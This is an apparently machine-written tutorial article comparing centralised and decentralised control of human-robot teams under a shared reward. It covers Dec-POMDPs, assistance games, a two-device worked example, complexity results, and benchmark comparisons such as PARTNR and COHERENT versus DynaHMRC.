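# Centralised and decentralised control of human-robot teams with a shared reward

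## A human and a robot working for one reward

A human-robot team is a person and a robot working on the same task, such as assembling a product, tidying a room or repairing a machine. Researchers often model such a team as two agents (things that choose actions) with a shared reward, which is a single numerical measure of success that both agents try to maximise. In this model, neither agent can gain at the other's expense, so the only problem is how to coordinate. Control of the team can be centralised or decentralised. Under centralised control, one planner receives all the observations and chooses both agents' actions. Under decentralised control, the human and the robot each choose their own actions based on their own observations.

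### The decision models

The mathematics starts with a single agent. The *state* is everything in the world that currently matters to the task, such as where the robot stands and which machine is broken. At each step the agent takes an *action*, the state changes with some probability that depends on that action, and the agent earns a reward. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole task, often with later rewards discounted. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed, and the best policy has the highest expected return.

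If the agent sees the state exactly, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Real sensors rarely measure the state exactly. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives an *observation*, which may be noisy or incomplete. For example, a laser range-finder gives the same reading whether or not there is a box just outside its field of view. Since one observation can fit several states, the policy takes the whole history of observations as its input to help tell them apart.

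Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, extended the POMDP to several agents. One of their motivating cases is a pair of robots pushing a box, where any time spent talking is time not spent pushing. In the resulting model, the decentralised POMDP or Dec-POMDP, each agent receives its own observations and picks its own action. The next state and the reward depend on everybody's actions together. A solution is a *joint policy*, which for a human and a robot means a pair of policies chosen to work together. (Finding the best pair is provably much harder than solving an MDP.)

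The agents in this definition can be people as well as machines. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) used a Dec-POMDP to describe a person and a robot arm playing a building game with nine coloured pieces. Each player has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their side. The state consists of the pieces on the grid, the two private pictures and whose turn it is. Both players see the pieces and hear every message, but neither sees the other's picture. The team earns a reward for a structure that matches both pictures and loses reward for wasted time, needless corrections and impossible moves.

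### What a shared reward measures

A reward is shared when the same number goes to both agents for the same event. A repair that the human makes counts for the robot exactly as much as one the robot makes. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, put an assistant and a person together in a version of the building game Minecraft, where every correct placement or removal of a block earns +1 and every incorrect one −1, no matter who did it. For a pair of policies, the quantity to maximise is the joint expected return:

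$$J(\pi_{\text{human}}, \pi_{\text{robot}}) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the shared reward at the first step, $r_2$ is the reward at the second, and so on up to the last step, $T$. Each reward depends on the state at that step and on both agents' actions. The discount factor for later rewards is $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all random outcomes.

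Rewards for working teams have more parts. In *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026), the team earns a task's full value if it finishes by the deadline and a shrinking share afterwards. Unfinished tasks reduce the reward slightly at every step. The reward also falls when people have to switch tasks, when team members select incompatible tasks and when their controls conflict.

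The agents need not see any of these numbers while they work. *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty* (2014) notes that the reward typically serves only to specify the objective. A designer uses it to compare policies beforehand. This is convenient for the robot, but it means the shared reward is an assumption about what the human is trying to do, and that assumption can be wrong.

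The assumption of a single shared reward is most obviously wrong about effort. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, built a household robot that decides at each step whether to do a job itself or ask the person. They started by measuring the expected time each agent would need, with a penalty for likely failures, and then corrected three faults in this measure. It gave the robot's time and the person's time equal weight, so they multiplied the person's time by a factor $\alpha$. They had also assumed that the person always agrees to help, so they divided the person's time by the estimated probability of a yes. Finally, the measure left out what the person had asked for, so they made explicit requests constraints on the plan. With $\alpha = 2$ and an even chance of agreement, a step that takes the person 30 seconds counts as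 120 seconds. In trials with 18 people, more than three quarters preferred the full system to one built on a language model alone, though that comparison does not isolate the effect of the corrections.

A single reward for the whole team can also hide who bears the fatigue and strain. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes planners that weigh completion time against the worker's energy expenditure and mental workload, and others that limit either the whole team's fatigue or one individual's. Whether to limit team or individual fatigue is a question of fairness, which designers decide when they choose the reward, even if they do not realise it.

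People may also simply prefer one job to another. Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, point out that people readily give up heavy lifting but can be frustrated when they are told to do one light job and had meant to do another, even if both strain the body equally. Their system lets the person start on anything. A camera tracks which objects the person is handling, and the robot takes the job with the lowest penalty that does not get in the way. A spoken preference raises or lowers a job's penalty a hundredfold. The 14 participants in their experiment did not report a higher workload for having this freedom.

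The reward can therefore include effort and known preferences, but somebody has to decide how to weigh them against the rest of the reward. The shared-reward model does not fit a human and a robot with separate aims. For example, the human may want to learn the repair by doing it slowly, while the robot maximises machines fixed per hour. They are then maximising different things, and better planning would not change that.

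### When the robot does not know the reward

Two agents can share a reward even if only one of them knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which the reward depends on a hidden parameter, $\theta$, that only the human observes. In the paper's example, the human and the robot make office supplies, and $\theta$ is how much the human values paperclips relative to staples. The robot receives the human's actual reward. Nobody has to specify separately that the robot should learn or the human should teach, because both activities increase the reward that both agents maximise.

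Later authors call such models assistance games. The hidden parameter can have a very large number of possible values. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, it is a house plan that only the human sees, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. The games also differ in which player lacks information. In the building game of Mangalindan and colleagues, each side knows half of the goal, so the human has as much to learn as the robot.

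### Three questions inside the word "centralised"

Authors use "centralised" for at least three different things, and a team can be centralised in one respect and not in another. It helps to keep three questions apart:

1. Who computes the plan?
2. Who sees which observations?
3. Who chooses the actions while the task runs?

The first and third differ in most work on Dec-POMDPs. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, assume that a single computation with access to the whole model produces all the policies before the task begins. Each agent then carries out its own policy, knowing only the joint policy and its own history of actions and observations. They write that "computation of the plan is centralized, while execution is decentralized". The same division appears when the policies come from training instead of planning.

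Control theorists use the term *information structure* for who knows what in a system, and when (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013, *Decentralized stochastic control*). The controllers may share everything they have seen and done, as over an open headset in a repair shop, or they may share nothing and work in silence. Between these extremes, information may arrive a fixed number of steps late, as through a slow message relay, or all at once at regular intervals, as in an hourly meeting.

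Shared observations and central control are separate properties of a team, although they often go together. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) combines them in its definition, calling a process decentralised because no agent controls all of it and no agent has a full view of the state. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separates them more carefully, observing that the standard models in which all agents see the same information do not specify whether one controller picks everyone's action or each agent picks its own. In theory the difference hardly matters, because a human and a robot who see the same things and follow the same joint policy will take the same actions a single controller would have chosen. It matters a good deal with a real person, who can depart from the policy.

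The answers may even change during a task. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) considers aircraft and boats that evacuate patients with intermittent radio contact. Agents that are in contact share what they know and follow a common plan, while the rest rely on their own observations. The states, actions and rewards stay the same throughout.

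### Three arrangements

Of the possible combinations of answers, three matter most for a human and a robot.

| Arrangement | Who computes the plan | Who sees what during the task | Who chooses the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised control | One planner | The planner receives both agents' observations | The planner, for both agents |
| Decentralised control with prior agreement | One joint computation before the start | Each agent has its own observations | Each agent, following its half of the joint policy |
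| Decentralised control without prior agreement | Each agent separately | Each agent has its own observations | Each agent, by a policy the other may not know |

Centralised control treats the team as one agent whose every action combines a human action and a robot action. As Al-Husseini and colleagues say, this kind of planning is possible when communication is free, reliable and instant, or when individual agents can see the entire state. It also needs a human who does what the planner picks.

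If the human and the robot agree on a joint policy beforehand, they don't need a communication link during the task. Each knows the policy and follows it, so each can predict how the other will respond to any given observation, but neither can know which observation the other has just made. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their optimal pair of policies as the best that the human and the robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human observes $\theta$. They add that computing this pair is not the same as solving the game, because a robot in the real world is also uncertain about what its partner will do. An optimal joint policy is therefore useful as a standard for measuring teams, but it does not reliably predict how an unprepared person will behave.

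Without prior agreement, the two agents still share a reward, but their policies are not common knowledge. Research on *ad hoc teamwork* deals with this case. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines it as collaboration with new teammates without prior coordination. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists its key assumptions: no coordination beforehand, no control over the teammates, and teammates who behave collaboratively. In *Moving Out* (2025), which studies people and AI agents moving objects together, the human's policy is drawn from a probability distribution that the AI agent does not know, and the agent needs a policy that does well on average over such draws.

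Agreement between a human and a robot is a matter of degree. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a human and an assistant who learn while playing an assistance game for $T$ rounds. They measured how far the pair's total reward falls short of a fixed fraction (about 63%) of what the best joint policy would have earned. When the two learn separately, the paper's algorithms guarantee that this shortfall grows no faster than roughly $T^{3/4}$. If the two also share a codebook from the start, which translates sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant, the guarantee tightens to roughly $\sqrt{T}$. These are upper limits, so they do not prove that a pair without the codebook must do worse. Both guarantees also require the human to learn in a prescribed way, which the maker of a robot cannot dictate.

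### The two-device example

A small game makes it possible to compare the arrangements with actual numbers. Two devices, L and R, need repair, and one of them is urgent. Each is the urgent one with probability 1/2. The human sees which it is and the robot does not. Both then choose a device at the same moment, and the team receives one shared reward:

| Choices | L is urgent | R is urgent |
|---|---|---|
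| Both go to L | 10 | 4 |
| Both go to R | 4 | 10 |
| They split up | 0 | 0 |

A repair needs both agents, so they earn no reward if they split up. Repairing the less urgent device together still earns some reward. Both agents know all of these rules, including the probabilities.

This is a Dec-POMDP that lasts a single step. The state is the identity of the urgent device, and each agent has two actions. The human's observation reveals the state, while the robot's observation is uninformative. Game theorists would call this a collaborative Bayesian game, which *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* (2011) defines as a game where players hold private information and receive identical payoffs. It can also be read as an assistance game whose hidden parameter $\theta$ is the urgent device. Unlike the assistant in the version that Ananthakrishnan and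 colleagues study, the robot cannot see which way the human walks before it acts, because both choose at the same time.

The basic game does not let the human and the robot send each other messages, so any arrangement that passes the human's observation to a planner or to the robot adds a communication channel. The payoffs do not depend on how far the human has to walk, how tired the human is, or which device the human would rather repair.

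## Centralised control: one planner chooses both actions

### From two agents to one

Under centralised control, the human and the robot are in effect a single agent with two bodies. *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) gives the formal model, the multi-agent POMDP (MPOMDP). This is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents share every observation over a channel with no noise, delay or reward penalty.

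An MPOMDP is mathematically an ordinary POMDP for one agent. Its action is the *joint action* $a = (a_{\text{human}}, a_{\text{robot}})$ and its observation is the joint observation $o = (o_{\text{human}}, o_{\text{robot}})$, so any method that solves POMDPs will solve it. The planner can compress everything the team has seen and done into a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After a joint action $a$ and a joint observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one, $b'$:

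$$b'(s') = \frac{\Pr(o \mid a, s') \sum_{s} \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the joint action. The factor in front gives more weight to states that fit both observations, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a person hears a machine grinding while the robot's sensor registers heat, the planner can combine both observations in one belief, whereas without communication each agent has only its own.

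Sometimes the two observations together reveal the state exactly, even if neither does so alone. *Task-Oriented Data Compression for Multi-Agent Communications Over Bit-Budgeted Channels* (2020) assumes this, so the joint observation can be used in place of the state. The planner then needs only a rule that assigns a joint action to each state, and does not have to maintain a belief. This simpler model is called a multi-agent MDP.

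The planner need not be a separate machine. Al-Husseini and colleagues prove that their semi-decentralised model contains the MPOMDP as a special case by adding an imaginary agent that works like a blackboard. Every action and observation is written on the blackboard immediately, and each agent then takes its part of the joint action from a policy that depends on everything written there. In a human-robot team, a computer inside the robot could hold the blackboard, as long as it received the person's observations and the person followed its instructions.

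### How the number of choices grows

A planner that treats the team as one agent has to choose among all combinations of its members' actions. If the human and the robot have seven actions each, there are 7 × 7 = 49 pairs, and a third agent with seven actions would raise the number to 343. Observations multiply in the same way, so five possible observations each give 25 joint observations. A single step can therefore unfold in 49 × 25 = 1,225 ways, and two steps in about 1.5 million.

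Seven is a realistic number of action types. In *DynaHMRC*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied teams of household robots that included a robot arm on a mobile base. This robot can navigate, open, pick up, place, shift its position slightly, communicate and wait. Most of these actions also need an object or a destination, so the number of options is much larger.

The same study shows how this growth affects a planner. One of its baselines was Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. The planner had access to all the robots' observations and searched over their joint actions, after hand-written rules had removed impossible and irrelevant moves. On a packing task of medium difficulty, it succeeded in 67% of trials with two kinds of robot in the team, 22% with three and none with four. There were only 9 to 27 trials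 for each team size, but the decline is consistent with that growth. A team of one human and one robot is at the easy end of this range.

### Why the best central plan is an upper bound

No decentralised pair of policies can earn more on average than the best central policy for the same task. The proof is a short argument about imitation. Take any policy for the human and any policy for the robot. A central planner that sees both agents' observations can work out what each policy would do next and order exactly those two actions. It then earns the same expected return as the pair. The best central policy must be at least as good as this imitation, so

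$$\max_{\pi_{\text{human}},\, \pi_{\text{robot}}} J(\pi_{\text{human}}, \pi_{\text{robot}}) \;\le\; \max_{\pi_{\text{central}}} J(\pi_{\text{central}})$$

The central planner can also do things that no decentralised pair can, such as sending the robot somewhere because of something that only the human saw. Centralised and decentralised control achieve the same shared reward when this ability doesn't increase it.

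*An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) uses the inequality to help search for good decentralised policies. It first solves the centralised problem, then adds the result to the search as an upper limit on the value of any solution. Finding this limit takes a lot of computation because solving a POMDP is hard, and the authors conclude that only experiments can show when the extra work is worthwhile.

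In the two-device example, the central planner receives the human's observation and therefore knows which device is urgent. It sends both agents to L when L is urgent and both to R when R is urgent:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 = 10$$

No outcome in the game gives a reward above 10, so no other arrangement can do better than this. The result depends on the human's observation arriving before the planner chooses. If it arrived later, the planner's best option would be to guess at one device and send both agents to it, for an average reward of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 = 7$. Having the observation in time therefore raises the average reward by 3.

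### What the bound assumes

A real team can count on the full 10 only under four assumptions:

1. *Both agents' observations reach the planner completely and on time.* As *Task-Oriented Data Compression for Multi-Agent Communications Over Bit-Budgeted Channels* points out, this takes a permanent link of unlimited capacity, which many remote sites do not have. A person adds a further difficulty, since much of what people see and hear never passes through a sensor. They have to say it, type it or tap it on a screen.
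2. *The planner has the right reward.* Suppose that someone entered the 10 and the 4 the wrong way round. The planner would send both agents to the less urgent device every time, and would earn 4 while predicting 10.
3. *The planner has an accurate model of the task.* This covers how actions change the world and how observations relate to it. A planner whose model allowed one agent to complete a repair alone might send the human to one device and the robot to the other. It would earn 0.
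4. *The human does what the plan says.* If the person went to the other device one time in five, the average would drop from 10 to 8, because the pair earns nothing when it splits up.

Engineers can enforce the fourth assumption for a robot by programming it to obey, but they cannot program a person, who may depart from a plan for good or bad reasons.

### A planner for a person and a robot searching together

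Dalmasso, Domínguez-Vidal and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Task Representation for Human–Robot Collaborative Navigation*, built a robot that plans for its human partner as well as for itself. The two search for small objects on the ground in a large area with walls and columns. The robot divides the area into blocks and gives each a reward proportional to the chance of finding the objects there. The reward shrinks as either partner searches the block, so a good joint plan sends the two to different places.

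The robot first works out a set of paths for each partner separately, because a person and a wheeled robot can move in different ways. It then uses Monte Carlo tree search to combine these paths into joint plans. Each node in the search tree records each partner's current movement and the time left in it. When one partner finishes a movement, the planner chooses a new one for that partner only, so it considers every pair of options only when both finish at the same time. Finally, the robot compares the plans by total reward, including a penalty for movement, and sends the best one to the person's phone as two paths on a map.

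Besides following the line, the person can use buttons on the phone to announce their own goal, give the robot a goal, or request a new plan, which also rejects the current one. So although one computation produces both paths, it does not control the person's movements. The authors call their method a "decentralized variant" of tree search because, they argue, a planner for a team that includes people must work from locally available information.

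They tested it in 21 searches with 19 volunteers, in an outdoor area of about 750 square metres. Excluding searches with technical faults, every search ended with the objects found, after an average of 316 seconds and with 68% of the area explored. By the robot's estimate, the two partners covered roughly equal ground. People mostly either left both goals to the robot or set both themselves. The trials did not compare joint planning with a robot that planned only for itself, so they show that joint planning is workable with real people, but not that it is faster.

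The phone trials before these searches illustrate how hard it is to keep a planner informed. Twenty volunteers each searched with a research assistant, and the two communicated only through the phones. Volunteers reported their position 6.4 times a minute on average, while the assistant, who knew what the robot would need, did so 15.6 times. The robot has to reconstruct the person's path from these reports, and Dalmasso and colleagues set 10 seconds as the longest acceptable gap between reports. About 73% of the volunteers' reports met this limit, compared with 91% of the assistant's. In a further trial with 30 people, a reminder that vibrated the phone and made the button blink increased the proportion of timely reports by about 7%. A small message at the bottom of the screen made people report less often.

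### The PARTNR household benchmark

Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2025), in *PARTNR*, compared the two kinds of control directly. Their benchmark consists of 100,000 household tasks in 60 simulated houses, with 5,819 different objects. A simulated human and a simulated Spot, the four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, receive an instruction in plain English and carry it out together. The tasks are of four kinds:

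- Either agent can do any part in any order, as in moving all the dirty plates to the sink.
- Objects have to end up in a certain arrangement, such as books next to each other on a shelf.
- The order matters, for example when the candles must leave the dining table before the plates arrive.
- Some steps are beyond the robot, such as washing dishes.

A language model wrote the instructions and the small programs that check the result. The researchers ran the instructions through the simulator to remove impossible ones, and people then attempted the tasks to find any that remained. Tasks have 4.7 conditions on average, and the agents must meet all of a task's conditions to succeed.

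A language model picks the next skill, such as exploring a room, opening a cupboard or picking up an object, and lower-level software carries it out. The model bases its choice on a written description of the house and a list of past actions. In the centralised version, one model chose for both the human and the robot, with complete information about both. In the decentralised version, each agent had its own model, which had to infer what the other agent was doing. A third version had a single agent working alone. All three used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The agents were given the layout of the house but had to find the objects.

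| Who chooses the actions | Simulation steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One model for both agents (centralised) | 2,298 | 0.74 |
| One model for each agent (decentralised) | 3,295 | 0.73 |
| One agent alone | 2,519 | 0.73 |

The centralised and decentralised pairs finished the task almost equally often, but the decentralised pair needed 43% more steps. It was also 31% slower than one agent alone. The researchers traced part of the delay to wasted work, such as moving an irrelevant object or redoing what the other agent had already done. The proportion of actions that brought the task no closer to completion was 300% higher for the decentralised pair than for the single agent.

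The gap of about 1,000 steps has two possible sources. The central model had more information than either separate model, and it did not need to predict a partner because it chose both actions itself. The comparison changes both factors at once, so their effects cannot be separated. Later experiments on PARTNR vary what the partners share.

Under central control, adding a second body saved only 9% of the steps that a single agent needed. Giving the central model the locations of all the objects helped much more, cutting its steps from 2,298 to 1,347, which suggests that much of the time was spent searching.

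Other changes to the decentralised pair mattered more than the control arrangement did. The results above used idealised skills, which draw on the simulator's own information, so the robot rarely fails to carry out an action. With skills learned by neural networks, the number of steps rose from 3,295 to 6,495 and success fell to 0.57. When the agents also had to recognise objects with their own cameras, steps rose to 12,491 and success fell to 0.30. Giving the model examples of similar tasks did not help (3,467 steps, 0.71 success). After training on the large model's successful runs, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B performed about as well as the large model (3,229 steps, 0.70 success) and ran 8.6 times faster.

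A language model played the human in all these runs. In the centralised version, the same model controlled both the robot and the simulated person, so the person obeyed every instruction. The figure of 2,298 steps therefore measures how central control performs when the human always obeys.

### What happened with real people

Chang and colleagues then had 129 non-experts work on 1,000 of the tasks, using a keyboard and mouse to move the simulated human. Some worked alone, some with another person who operated the robot, and others with a robot controlled by a language model, either the large Llama model or the small trained one.

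| Team | Simulation steps | Success rate | Share of the work done by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 3,047 | 0.93 | – |
| Two people, one operating the robot | 2,370 | 0.93 | 59% |
| One person and a robot run by the large model | 4,268 | 0.91 | 16% |
| One person and a robot run by the small trained model | 3,443 | 0.92 | 26% |

Two people finished in 22% fewer steps than one. With a robot run by the large model, the person needed 40% more steps than when working alone. The small model's robot slowed people down by 13% and also took over more of the work. The researchers attribute the small model's advantage to its speed, since people spent less time waiting for it to answer.

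Wasted actions do not explain the slowdown. Two people working together wasted 15% of their actions, more than either team with a model-driven robot (12% and 13%), yet they were the fastest. The robot was some help in searching. The team with the small model's robot picked up its first object after 2,165 steps, sooner than a person alone (2,459), but lost time later in the task.

All the teams with a real person were decentralised, so nobody tested central control of a person. It is hard to see how anyone could have, except by giving people orders and relying on them to comply. The trials also suggest that a simulated human is a poor substitute for a real one. With real partners, the robots' teams succeeded more than 90% of the time, because people noticed the robot's mistakes and worked around them, which the language model that played the human could not do.

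Chang and colleagues first released the paper in November 2024 and used two versions of Llama 3.1 from that summer. The comparison between one person and two does not depend on any model and should still be valid. The size of the slowdown caused by a robot is specific to those models, and the experiments cannot show whether a robot with a 2026 model would slow people down or speed them up.

### Why a real central planner can fall short

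The upper bound compares the best possible central policy with the best possible decentralised pair. Experiments compare the policies that somebody managed to build. Let $J^*_C$ and $J^*_D$ be the best achievable returns under centralised and decentralised control, and let $\ell_C$ and $\ell_D$ be the amounts by which the actual policies fall short of them. The measured advantage of central control is then

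$$(J^*_C - J^*_D) - (\ell_C - \ell_D)$$

The theorem guarantees only that the first bracket is never negative. If the central planner makes large enough mistakes, the second bracket outweighs the first and the decentralised team earns more. In the two-device example, a central planner that misread the human's observation in 60% of cases would earn $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 4 = 6.4$, less than the 7 it could earn by ignoring the observation and always sending both agents to L.

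PARTNR reports such a shortfall. When told where all the objects were, the central language model completed 74% of the tasks, while a hand-written central planner completed 84%. The hand-written planner also had access to the program that checks the result, so the comparison favours it. Still, sharing would not prevent the language model's typical errors, such as undoing a completed step or putting an object on the wrong piece of furniture.

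In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks*, Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) used the bound to find out how many of a robot team's errors came from poor communication. Teams of three robots had to make a decision, such as whether it was safe to serve a sandwich or to admit a patient to an MRI scan. Each robot had its own camera view, and usually some facts that the others lacked. A language model with vision controlled each robot, and the robots exchanged messages before voting. The researchers compared these teams with a "Central Controller", a single model that received all the images and facts, directed all the robots and made the decision. The robots kept the same limits on movement and access, so the controller still had to gather the evidence.

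If the central controller does much better than the team, communication is the bottleneck. In the hospital task, this gap vanished in two situations. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, the newest models in the study, already solved 92% of the easier cases by talking freely, so there was little left to gain. On the harder cases, GPT-5.6 luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had all the available information under central control but could not make use of it, and they solved at most a quarter.

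The researchers also tested a structured discussion in which the robots pool what they know, list what is missing, and announce each inspection beforehand. In a bedroom task about delivering medicine, teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the right decision 85% of the time with this procedure, against 67% for the central controller with the same model. The teams found and reported all the necessary evidence in 58% of runs, against 25% for the controller. The controller tended to explore badly, for instance by moving the cameras before it had established what to look for. For this reason, Teymoorianfard and colleagues call their controller only an approximate upper bound. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because a central planner could have copied the team's inspections one by one, although this one did not. A central model with an equally careful procedure might well have done better.

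The other recent comparison pits a centralised system called COHERENT against DynaHMRC, the decentralised system that Yu and colleagues developed for household robots. In COHERENT, one language model receives every robot's observations and the full history, and issues all the commands. In DynaHMRC, each robot has its own model. The robots describe their abilities to each other, elect a leader who proposes a division of labour, and hold a discussion at regular intervals, but each one chooses its own actions. When both systems used GPT-4o, another model from 2024, the decentralised one succeeded more often:

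| Kinds of robot in the team | Success, centralised (COHERENT) | Success, decentralised (DynaHMRC) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 80% |
| 3 | 53% | 80% |
| 4 | 56% | 86% |

Yu and colleagues blame the amount of information the central model has to process at once. It used about 6,700 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per decision, while a single DynaHMRC robot typically used roughly 3,500. Important details, such as what a particular arm can reach, may get lost or go out of date in the larger summary. However, DynaHMRC's many separate models and discussions used about 1.8 times as many tokens per task, so the systems were not compared at equal token use. DynaHMRC also did not always do better. When the drone dropped out of a team of four, COHERENT succeeded 52% of the time and DynaHMRC 41%.

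One failed run shows how a central planner's mistake can affect the whole team. A fixed arm, a mobile arm and a drone had to put a book, a fork and a bar of soap on a tray. By step 9, the central model had wrongly counted a tube of toothpaste as one of the three objects. Once the soap was also on the tray, the model treated the job as finished or nearly finished and repeatedly told the robots to wait. It didn't order the fixed arm to pick up the fork until step 27, and the arm could not find it. The run ended at step 30 without the fork on the tray.

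The developers of the rival system chose this example, so it explains a type of failure without showing how common it is. DynaHMRC's robots also acted on wrong information. They continued jobs that were already complete, and sometimes two of them grabbed the same object. Such an error usually misdirects one or two robots while the rest keep working, although a bad plan from the elected leader could misdirect them all. In COHERENT, one model directs every robot, so one wrong entry in its list stopped the whole team.

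## Decentralised control: a joint policy agreed in advance

A human and a robot can agree on a joint policy before a task, just as two people about to search a building without radios would first agree on who takes which floor and where to meet. The best joint policy is usually much harder to compute than the best central plan.

### Why separate observations make planning hard

The pair maximises the same joint expected return $J$ as a central planner. Only the inputs to the decisions are different. Let $h_{\text{human}}$ and $h_{\text{robot}}$ be the histories of what each agent has observed and done. The problem is then

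$$\max_{\pi_{\text{human}},\,\pi_{\text{robot}}} J(\pi_{\text{human}}, \pi_{\text{robot}}) \quad \text{where} \quad a_{\text{human}} = \pi_{\text{human}}(h_{\text{human}}), \quad a_{\text{robot}} = \pi_{\text{robot}}(h_{\text{robot}})$$

A central planner can compress its whole history into a belief about the state of the world, but a robot whose observations are separate from the human's also needs probabilities for the human's history. Suppose a robot in a repair shop is deciding whether to fetch a spare part. It should go only if the human isn't already going, which depends on what the human has seen. The human's best action depends in turn on what the robot may have seen and on what the robot expects of the human. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that these beliefs about beliefs go on without end and in general have no finite summary.

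Without a summary of the history, a policy has to specify an action for every possible history. Suppose two agents each have two actions and receive one of two observations after every step. Over three steps, each agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories. That gives each agent $2^7 = 128$ policies, and the pair 16,384 joint policies. The number of joint policies rises to about a billion with a fourth step and about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ with a fifth.

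### How hard the problem is

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem's description. For the Dec-POMDP, Bernstein and colleagues classified the problem of deciding whether any joint policy achieves at least a given amount of reward, in tasks with fewer steps than states.

| Model | Who decides, and on what information | Complexity | Time for an exact solution, in the worst case |
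|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | One agent that sees the state | P-complete | Polynomial |
| POMDP | One agent with partial observations | PSPACE-complete | Exponential with known methods |
| Dec-POMDP | Two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete | Probably doubly exponential |

Central control of a human and a robot belongs in the POMDP row, because the planner acts as a single agent.

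NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, meaning time that may double with each symbol added to the problem's description. A *complete* problem is in the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time method, so the Dec-POMDP has none either. "Doubly exponential" means that the exponent grows exponentially, as in the count of joint policies above.

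The proof by Bernstein and colleagues shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with a puzzle known to be NEXP-complete, tiling a huge square floor so that neighbouring tiles match, and turns it into a game for two agents. Each agent learns the position of one randomly chosen square, one binary digit at a time, and names a tile for it without knowing the other agent's square. The pair loses a point if the squares are the same or adjacent and the tiles don't fit.

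To be certain of never losing, both agents must have memorised the same correct tiling of the entire floor. A floor of 1,024 by 1,024 has more than a million squares, yet the game lasts only about 40 steps, because each of the four coordinates needs only ten binary digits. A central planner that saw both squares could pick two tiles that fit each other.

These results describe the worst case. Many small problems are easy, but a short task can still be hard. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) proves that finding the best joint policy is NP-hard even for two agents and a single step, if the agents share no information. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Finding the best joint policy is also NP-hard for longer tasks in which the agents share everything one step late.

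### The coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, turned the problem back into one with a single decision-maker by imagining a *coordinator* that sees only what both agents know. The coordinator gives each agent a rule for choosing actions based on its private information.

Mahajan and Mannan explain why the coordinator has to choose rules. A single calculation that both agents can follow must use information that both have. If it chose actions directly, neither agent could act on anything it alone had seen. The method works as follows:

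1. Divide the information in two. The *common information* is what both agents know and remember, such as moves made in plain view. Everything else is one agent's *private information*.
2. Show the coordinator the common information only.
3. Let it choose a *prescription* for each agent. This is a rule that assigns an action to every possible piece of private information, such as "if the motor is hot, switch it off; otherwise fetch the part".
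4. Each agent applies its prescription to its own private information and takes the resulting action.
5. Some new information may become common. The coordinator uses it to update its belief, and the cycle repeats.

The coordinator's belief covers the state $s$ and both agents' private information, $p_{\text{human}}$ and $p_{\text{robot}}$:

$$\Pi_t(s, p_{\text{human}}, p_{\text{robot}}) = \Pr(s, p_{\text{human}}, p_{\text{robot}} \mid \text{common information and past prescriptions})$$

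The coordinator chose both agents' rules, so it can predict what each would do with any piece of private information. It therefore doesn't need to model what each agent believes about the other's beliefs.

From the coordinator's point of view, this is an ordinary POMDP. The hidden state is the state of the world together with both agents' private information. An action is a pair of prescriptions, $\gamma_{\text{human}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{robot}}$, and an observation is whatever has just become common. The best prescriptions come from working backwards from the last step:

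$$V_t(\Pi) = \max_{\gamma_{\text{human}},\, \gamma_{\text{robot}}} \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + V_{t+1}(\Pi') \,\right]$$

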